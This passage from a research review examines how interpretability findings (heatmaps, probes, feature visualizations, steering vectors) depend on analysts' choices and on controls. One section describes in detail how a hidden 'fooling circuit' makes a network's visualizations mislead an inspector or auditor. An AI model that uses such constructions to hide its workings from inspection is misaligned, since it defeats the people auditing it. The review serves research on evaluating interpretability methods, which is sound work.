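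A more direct test would apply Makou and colleagues' transfer tests to only those of Mahale's circuits that come close to the full model's performance. If the edges found under one setting also improved the circuits found under another, the early-layer and late-layer claims would look like partial descriptions of one mechanism, though either would still mislead a reader who took it as complete.

### Pictures, heatmaps and steering vectors

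No crossed study of this scope seems to exist for feature visualization, input attribution or steering. Bansal and colleagues changed their heatmap settings one at a time. Robertson and colleagues varied the layer and the steering coefficient together, but they did so to find the best combination rather than to see how often conclusions differ.

Hundia and colleagues came closest, since their free-text sweep over layers, strengths and reading positions covers 330 specifications for each behaviour and model. If a behaviour counts as steerable when, for example, its score rises by at least 0.2, one could use such a sweep to calculate how often two researchers who each chose one specification would disagree about whether the behaviour is steerable.

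Turning each result into a claim by a fixed rule is harder than computing the results. The grid of 1,080 feature visualizations sketched earlier would take about a working day to compute for one unit. For heatmaps, a program could report which of several marked regions has the highest total score. For an optimized image, a person or another model has to label what it depicts, and the choice of labeler adds another setting to the grid.

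## Tests in which the right answer is known

Rerunning an analysis under many settings shows how much the results disagree, but not which are right. To find that out, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. They can destroy what a network has learned, so that a method has nothing to find, or build a known mechanism into the network. They can also ask people to use an explanation to predict something measurable, or compare a steering vector with vectors that don't represent any concept.

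### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In the best-known test of this kind, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018; "saliency map" is another name for a heatmap) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. They compared heatmaps of the same photograph before and after. If a heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change. They also trained networks to memorize shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

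Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. A method cannot help anyone find a fault in a trained model if it gives the same heatmap for one with randomized weights. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input would fail this test if a researcher discarded the sign of the scores when drawing the heatmap, but would pass if the researcher kept it. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap, and the absolute values of the scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

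*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that the test's result also depends on the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may produce a heatmap that highlights it, and that heatmap is also the right one for the trained network. The method can't then be judged by whether the two heatmaps are similar. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the heatmaps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's heatmap highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's heatmap highlighted both objects, so the method passed the test on this task. However, the evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye,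 a practice that Adebayo and colleagues wanted to replace.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers score the test. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two independent patches of static have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A "method" that ignored the network and printed fresh static every time would come out near the top. Plain gradients are noisy, and some of their good score may come from the noise.

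Their other objection is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should still leave it blank. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution, the smaller one makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were still correlated, so a method that showed a complete change would be wrong about such a network.

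This helps explain why guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the randomization test but beat plain gradients when researchers blur the highest-scoring patches and measure how far the output falls. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has settings that researchers must choose. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a heatmap changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

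More recent results depend heavily on how the randomization is done and how similarity is measured. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation between heatmaps before and after randomization of 0.02 at the fourth layer when layers were randomized from the top down, but 0.92 when that layer alone was randomized. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP looked almost completely insensitive to randomization on two similarity measures, which gave about 0.99 and 1.00, while SSIM gave 0.45 to 0.56.

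Researchers have tried to repair the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, describes a version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies another version to satellite and aerial images. This one measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes when the weights are random. A method that produces static for both the trained and the random network would show no increase, which deals with one of Binder and colleagues' objections, but the researcher now has to choose a measure of complexity.

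### Findings in a random language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to language. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of sentiment.

They first correlated each layer's principal components with the label "positive" or "negative", and some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, for example, about 30 of the 600 tests would fall below that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00008 here, and few chance correlations would have p-values that low.

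They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. Random layers scramble the information in the words without destroying it, so "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn the difference. Its success therefore need not be a fluke, and correcting for multiple tests does not help. The accuracy is real, but it is not evidence that the network computes sentiment, so this is a case of mismatch between measurement and claim.

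The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

Comparing the trained BERT with random networks changed several familiar findings. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions. If the threshold was the usual 5%, at least five of the random networks must have matched or beaten the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers, so the result does not prove that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb,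 only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the simple baseline.

A third experiment trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The model's word embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random networks, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

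In the place-name experiment, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. If they had randomized the embeddings too, everything the embeddings contain would have counted in the trained model's favor. The paper lists other possible comparisons, including networks with one random block, randomly rotated activations and partly trained models. Each tests a different claim, so a researcher can also select a result by trying several comparisons and reporting only the easiest to beat.

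### A network built to deceive its viewer

A researcher who plants a mechanism in a network knows what a correct visualization should show. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) planted a "fooling circuit" that makes a unit respond to one thing in photographs while its visualization shows another.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. They then connected these three units to three new ones, which compute in effect

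B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the large subtraction silences B, and A copies the feather unit. During visualization, E is 0, C is silent, and A copies the doughnut unit. The gradient then flows only through D, and the search for an image that activates A produces doughnuts. The classifier's job is easy because the search starts from noise and never comes close to a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

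They gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) such a circuit, and each unit then showed the picture for a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit show any pattern they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*, by replacing D with a filter they had written themselves.

Their other method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added filters with thresholds too high for natural images to reach. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

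Both constructions require full access to the model and assume that the person inspecting it uses a fixed visualization method. A company that wanted to mislead an auditor could meet those conditions. For an honest researcher, the constructions show only that a picture can correctly solve the optimization problem and still reveal nothing about how the unit responds to photographs.

To test whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues visualized the last-layer units of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. They fed the visualizations back into the network and compared the activations at every layer with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close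 to 0, so a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network, one visualization method and the units of one layer. A picture that repeats a single feature across a blank background should differ somewhat from a photograph, even if the feature matters. They accept this for low-level features, but they expect a useful picture to match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and the pictures they tested did not. The test does measure something that researchers had mostly judged by appearance, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend running it on every new visualization method.

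Geirhos and colleagues also consider what a viewer could learn from a perfect search, which finds the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with both activation values. A viewer who guesses the midpoint of those values for any other input is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the visualization guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

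The result also holds for very simple functions, as two linear functions of two inputs between 0 and 1 illustrate:

f(x1, x2) = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2
g(x1, x2) = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Among the listed classes of functions, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow reliable predictions of the activation itself. A viewer who knows that the function changes slowly enough can also tell which extreme an activation is closer to.

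Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show how often visualizations mislead in practice. A researcher who also looks at several optimized images, or at photographs with moderate activations, has more information than the theorem assumes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining visualizations with dataset examples and using them to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them.

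### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture explains a unit, it should help people predict the unit's behaviour. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using a task whose correct answers they could compute. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit. In one they covered the square patch that lowered the activation most, and in the other the patch that lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

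The participants, recruited online, first saw one of four sets of reference images or no images. The sets were nine optimized images made with the method of Olah and colleagues, nine photographs that activate the unit, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Each of the five conditions had 50 participants.

Participants who saw optimized images chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had no visual aid. Participants who saw one of the other three kinds of image scored 66% to 67%, and the differences among the four visual aids were not statistically significant. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs, so carelessness among the online participants probably does not explain the low scores.

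Two simple rules were each right 63% of the time without any reference images. One was to always choose the version in which the main object stayed visible, and the other was to choose the version whose covered patch had less contrast. With the optimized images, people were right about five percentage points more often than they could have been by assuming that the network responds to the main object.

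In an earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), people had to choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. Optimized images helped them choose, but ordinary photographs helped more. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same result online.

These experiments used a single network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the second task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images. Participants had to distinguish the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time, and optimized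 images helped less for every model tested with both. Accuracy fell sharply when the choice was harder.

The choice of visualization settings was also a researcher degree of freedom in this study. Earlier researchers had tuned the standard settings for GoogLeNet, so using them unchanged might have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Tuning the settings for each network by eye would have introduced the researchers' preferences. The team instead stopped each search at a comparable level of activation and used a program to find the strength of the diversity term.

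Researchers have put much effort into regularizers that make optimized images look clearer, but in these tasks the images gave people no advantage over photographs, which require no optimization or regularizer. Better regularization can still improve on older visualizations, as Fel and colleagues found with MACO, but that does not make the images better than photographs. A researcher who tunes a regularizer until the picture looks convincing has no reason to expect an improvement over either older visualizations or photographs.

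The occlusions had one size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the feature that mattered. The occlusion experiment used only photographs that activate a unit very strongly, which favours references drawn from the same dataset. A unit might also respond to something that rarely appears in photographs, which an optimized image could reveal even if dataset examples did not. These studies also did not compare different regularizers on the same units. The occlusion task would suit such a comparison well, since it could show which of two settings helps people make better predictions.

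### Control directions for steering

In steering tests, a control vector that lacks the concept should not produce the concept's effect. Researchers disagree about how to make such a vector, and each kind of control rules out a different explanation for the effect.

The simplest control is a random direction with the same norm, which can rule out the size of the added vector as the explanation, but a single random direction is a weak comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of a category labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The steering vectors still had a considerably larger effect, but a different random direction might have raised the rate or left it unchanged.

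Using more random directions makes the comparison more stable, but it doesn't show whether a vector that beats them in one answer format will still have an effect in another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions. The vector's average standardized effect was about 4.9 with the original assignment of answers to letters and zero with the assignment reversed, and both figures hardly depended on which random directions the researchers drew.

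Shuffling labels is a stricter control. The researcher keeps the paired texts and the procedure but decides at random which text in each pair counts as showing the behaviour. If the resulting vectors have little effect, neither the texts nor the procedure can explain the original result.

The third control matches side effects. Two directions of equal norm can disturb a model to very different degrees, so a random direction may seem harmless only because the model hardly responds to it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore measure how much a vector changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts:

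κ = average over prompts of Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p and q are a token's probabilities without and with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. They adjust each direction's coefficient until κ lies between 0.09 and 0.11, which is roughly the change from 50–50 to 29–71 between two tokens. For small pushes, κ grows with the square of the coefficient, so if one direction produces four times the κ of another at the same coefficient, the weaker one gets twice the coefficient. They use only unrelated prompts for this adjustment, so they cannot tune the coefficient to the behaviour. If the steering vector still changes the behaviour more than the controls do, general disruption is not the reason.

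Raj used all three kinds of control, and the steering vectors beat each of them. Luo and colleagues got a more complicated result when they tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It raised the logit difference between the desired answer and the other one by 4.23. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all matched on side effects:

| Control directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions that beat the vector | Cosine with the vector of at least 0.5 |
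|---|---|---|---|
| Any random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The vector clearly beat the first two kinds. Against shuffled labels, the p-value was (1 + 4)/(320 + 1), or 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

But the four shuffled vectors that did better were nearly the same as the original, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Shuffling had failed to remove the concept. As an idealized example, suppose every pair's difference has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the average direction and the rest scattered. After the signs of n pairs are flipped at random, their average typically has a component of 0.6/√n along that direction and a total length of about 1/√n. The ratio of the two, which is the typical size of the cosine, is 0.6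 however many pairs the researcher collects. In Qwen3-14B, the predicted spread of the cosine was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Doing worse than such a control is weak evidence against a vector, so Luo and colleagues ask researchers to report how similar their controls are to the vector under test.

They also plotted effect against similarity for all 960 directions, an analysis they had not planned. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector (an angle of more than 70 degrees) had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Ordinary random directions averaged 26%. The groups differ in more than their cosines, and the data come from one behaviour at one layer, but the pattern agrees with the argument that behaviour alone cannot single out a steering direction. Reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90, so the vector has the right sign.

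A strict test is informative only if a good vector can pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore applied their full procedure, which also examines the items on which steering works worst, to a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. This vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but none of the passes held under a slightly weaker assumption about the randomness of the labels. The sycophancy vector failed the full procedure. Luo and colleagues add that researchers should plant directions of known similarity to learn how large an effect the test can detect before they conclude from a failure that an effect is absent.

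Another of their tests, which needs no control directions, checks whether a vector against sycophancy makes a model correct a user who is wrong and still agree with a user who is right. They wrote both kinds of prompt for 64 facts and scored each of the two models in two ways. The vector improved the score when the user was wrong in all four cases, but lowered it when the user was right in three of them, which suggests that it made the model contradict people in general. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because a vector for contradicting people could also outperform random directions. The result also depended on the measure. When three people rated free-text answers instead, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right, while Qwen barely improved.

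## Selective reporting: demonstrations, case reports and surveys

Sensitivity to a setting biases a result only if researchers choose the setting for the result it gives. Researchers have used deliberate searches to study how far such selection could move a result. The evidence on how often it happens consists mostly of single cases and small surveys.

### Searching for a favourable test

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treated selection as an optimization problem. They manipulated the tests that researchers use to rank attribution methods, not the heatmaps themselves. As in the deletion tests of Bansal and colleagues, a program replaces the highest-scoring pixels first, but here it continues until it has replaced the whole picture. The earlier the class score falls, the smaller the area under its curve, so a smaller area is better.

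Let F(e, a) be the quality of heatmap e according to the test with setting a, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. Let A be the set of settings that other researchers would accept. Someone who wants method m to look good on its own solves

maximize F(e_m, a) over all a in A

and someone who wants it to beat its rivals solves

maximize F(e_m, a) − Σ F(e_m′, a) over all a in A

where the sum runs over the rival methods m′. Wickstrøm and colleagues filled A with common choices from the literature: three numbers of pixels to replace at a time, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring), and heatmaps with or without normalization. That makes 18 settings, few enough to try them all.

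Changing only the replacement can reverse a ranking, as it did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Saliency scores best and LRP worst when the replacement is noise, but LRP scores best when it is blurring. Both replacements are common, so a researcher who favoured LRP could report only the blurring results without writing anything false.

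Other rankings were harder to change. Wickstrøm and colleagues ran the second search for each of the three methods on four datasets. In four of these 12 cases, the favoured method already came first under ordinary settings. In the other eight, the search put it first only three times: LRP on MNIST, and Saliency and KernelSHAP on a set of small chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the winner led by no more than 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the search did not change the winner in any case.

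However, it may have missed some reversals, because the formula rewards a method's lead over its rivals combined. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Saliency still came out slightly ahead of LRP (34.75 to 35.42) under the setting selected for LRP. One of the other 17 settings might have put LRP first.

Searching for a single method's best score produced larger but less meaningful changes. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Each score appears to be the sum of the curve's height at every step, so replacing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 would halve the number of steps and roughly halve the score, even for the same heatmap. This does not affect comparisons in which every method uses the same setting. As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all the settings.

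### Searching for a convenient model

An analyst can also keep the explanation method fixed and choose which model to explain. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after "p-hacking", trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value. The analyst searches for a model that gives the desired explanation and is at least as accurate as a baseline model. For example, a lender might look for an accurate credit model in which a protected characteristic such as ethnicity seems unimportant.

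Sharma and colleagues used 23 public datasets, each a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and found its most important feature by average absolute SHAP value. They then ran a program that trained and tuned other models for an hour, and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was not among the top three.

They found no qualifying model for about a third of the datasets, and for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. The search hardly counts as manipulation in that second group, because an honest analyst who used a more accurate model would probably also have reported different top features from the random forest's.

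The direction of an effect could also change. Height had a negative effect in some heart disease models that beat the baseline's accuracy, and a positive effect or none in others. A search aimed at both accuracy and explanation took six minutes on average to find a suitable model in the susceptible datasets. Datasets were more susceptible when their features carried overlapping information.

Models that make the same prediction can rank features differently, even if nobody searches for such cases. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models across 20 datasets. Of these pairs, 76.8% differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8.0% shared none. Two random rankings of ten features would differ on at least one of the top three 99% of the time and share none 29% of the time. The models probably agreed more than chance would predict, but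 an analyst could still often choose between different explanations.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, proposed a measure of this freedom, which they call explanation hackability. They collect all the models whose performance is close to the best and compute

XHack = 1 − max_f (share of these models that rank feature f in their top k)

If even the most widely shared feature is in the top three of only 40% of the models, XHack is 0.6. A comparison of two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets found that H2O's models disagreed more about which features matter, whichever performance measure and tolerance defined "close to the best". Some of this gap may come from how importance was measured, because the comparison used one method for all of AutoGluon's models but a different one for H2O's deep learning models than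 for its others.

XHack can also be 0 when manipulation is still possible, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it can't be. Suppose every model ranks income in its top three, but only half of them rank ethnicity there. XHack is 0 because of income, yet an analyst can still pick a model that makes ethnicity look unimportant. The measure also can't reach 1. With ten features and three top places per model, at least one feature must be in the top three of at least 30% of the models, so the maximum is 0.7. For someone worried about a particular feature, the share of models that rank it in their top three is more useful than XHack.

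These searches show what a motivated analyst could achieve with a given set of options and amount of time. A wider search might achieve more, and none of them shows how many analysts search at all. Still, if a top feature stays on top after an hour of deliberate attempts to displace it, a reader has less reason to worry that the analyst's motives influenced that result.

Ordinary selection may also be less deliberate. A researcher runs a short version of the same search when they try noise first, see their favourite method lose, and then think of a good reason to blur instead.

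### A layer chosen for its results

Researchers usually don't publish the settings they discard, so readers learn of actual cases of selection mainly from researchers who disclose them. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disclosed theirs in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models ordinary questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer. The model explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

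McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering layer for two of the models after seeing results. For Gemma 2 27B, they ran every experiment at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where the model recovered more often. For Llama 3.3 70B, the steering directions came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50, but they added them at layer 33 because this gave "higher-quality results". They acknowledge that choosing Llama's layer this way could introduce bias.

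Using Gemma's better layer can only have made Llama's lead smaller, because Gemma is one of the models that Llama outperformed. But the choice of layer for Llama may have inflated both the 3.8% and the lead. Layer 33 is 41% of the way through Llama, whereas they steered the other models between 48% and 62% of the way through. They hypothesize that earlier steering leaves a model more layers in which to correct the disturbance, so part of Llama's lead may come from the layer instead of the model.

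Their other claims depend less on the choice of layer. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering evidently caused the restarts. Switching off 26 autoencoder features associated with self-correction lowered Llama's rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features did not lower it. They had chosen the layer before this experiment and used the same one in both conditions. Llama's rate was similar with new prompts (5.0%) and with vectors made from Wikipedia articles (3.6%), but both checks kept the original steering procedure, so they do not test how much the choice of layer mattered.

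Readers can work all this out only because McKenzie and colleagues explained how they chose. They also describe abandoning a measure that used a language model to rate recoveries without an explicit restart. The model gave its highest-rated responses an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave them 3.3. Researchers who disclose this much may be more careful than most, so such cases are a poor guide to how common selection is.

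### Three accounts of one task

Two teams can also reach conflicting conclusions when neither has picked a favourable setting. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a conflict to argue that the field needs a system for auditing its experiments. The conflict involves three papers about small networks that learn to combine two permutations (reorderings of a few items) into the single permutation with the same effect.

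Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes permutations as matrices. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two permutations and finds the permutation that matches the product.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in a setup they describe as identical, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in a trivial one-dimensional case. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that send item 1 to place 5. A neuron's two inputs cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to its coset, and many neurons together identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well.

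Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on every input. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, the coset explanation never gave a minimum above zero. Their own explanation gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and they claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks.

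They concede that a minimum of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a proof poorly. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, and got results in the same direction. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

Lan and colleagues call the first two papers partially correct but "incomparable" because of inconsistent methods. That seems too strong, because the experimental setups matched and Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron has the structure they propose exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams observed. The teams differed in which pattern they looked for and how much they inferred from it. Nothing in the dispute suggests that either team hid an unfavourable result. Still, someone who had read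 only the first paper would not have known that a different explanation fitted most of its evidence.

Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing" to supplement peer review. Researchers would use a shared platform to post criticisms, replications, negative results and unfinished work at any time. They could trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines that remain open to revision. To encourage participation, the platform would publicly credit reviews and small contributions.

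Such a platform would give researchers somewhere to publish the settings that did not work, but they would still have to choose to do so. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users, whom they have not yet recruited.

### What people do when explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods about how they handle conflicting results. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

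In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a model that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on, or that it depends, and gave their reasons. In 33% of cases, they considered one method better in general, for example because its theory is sounder or its paper more recent. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they considered LIME and SHAP more suitable for tabular data.

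People who pick whichever explanation looks right will tend to confirm what they already believed. Only this appeal to intuition selects an explanation by its content. Someone who always uses SHAP may be using the wrong method, but does not choose it for the answer it gives.

According to the paper's summary, in 86% of responses people either used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work (95% confidence interval about 60% to 96%). Of these 12, seven had personal rules and five had no method. The other two participants suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Many of the personal rules, such as choosing the method that is easiest to use, do not depend on the result the method gives. The study concerned which explanations people rely on, and researchers may behave differently when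 they decide what to publish.

Some disagreements do not require choosing between methods, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts. The researcher then compares the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. They recommend reporting a real disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks. This procedure gives researchers an alternative to relying on intuition, but it does not show which method is right.

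### Why nobody knows the rate

Recent audits have examined what interpretability papers disclose, but not how many settings their authors tried. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and it checks ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods for such disclosures. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines how five papers report their evaluations of sparse autoencoders. It warns that a methods section cannot establish what a paper's authors did. For example, a reader cannot see a control that they ran but did not report.

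The same limitation applies to discarded settings. A researcher who tried eight layers and reported one may write the same methods section as a researcher who tried only that layer. No estimate of how often interpretability researchers select settings by their results has turned up so far. Reading more papers is unlikely to provide one, but anonymous surveys of researchers or complete logs of their experiments might. Psychologists can also look for a suspicious number of p-values just below 5%, but that check can't be applied to the many interpretability papers that report no p-values.

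## Preregistration and separate confirmation data

Nobody knows how often researchers choose settings because of the results those settings produce, but any researcher can keep this from biasing their final test. They can try as many settings as they like on one set of data, keep one, and test it on data that played no part in the choice. Preregistration adds a dated record of the plan, so readers can check that the setting was chosen before the test began.

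### The best of 110 useless settings

Exploratory work looks for patterns and turns them into hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis the researcher already holds. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), an early proposal for research on language processing, recommends registration only for confirmatory work, since exploration is meant to find out what is possible. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that when researchers present a pattern they found while exploring as one they had predicted, people become overconfident in the result, whether or not the researchers intended it.

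A search over layers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher tries a steering vector at 22 layers and 5 strengths, as Hundia and colleagues did, and scores all 110 runs on the same 50 two-choice questions. Suppose also that the vector is useless, so that the true accuracy of every run is 50%. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The highest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean on average, so the best run should score about 68%, or 18 points better than chance. A single run that the researcher had picked in advance would score that well less than 1% of the time.

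Correlation between the runs reduces the inflation. If every pair of scores had a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which gives about 13 points for ρ = 0.5 and 8 points for ρ = 0.8. Using more questions also reduces it. With 5,000 questions, even 110 independent runs would inflate the best score by less than 2 points.

On new questions, the expected score of the chosen run is 50% again, no matter how many settings the researcher tried. But the new questions can be used this way only once. If the researcher sees a disappointing result on them and then tries another layer, those questions have become part of the search.

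Even when settings are chosen on separate data, the choice limits what a study can claim. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used calibration data to choose a task, a layer and a strength for each model before the main comparison. The paper notes that because these settings were chosen for their strong effect, the experiment can show how steering works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

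### Freezing the layer and the strength

Raj's study of November 2026 applies this design to four models and seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj split the questions into one set for making the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. To choose the settings, Raj first tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1. Raj then tried nine coefficients at each of the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

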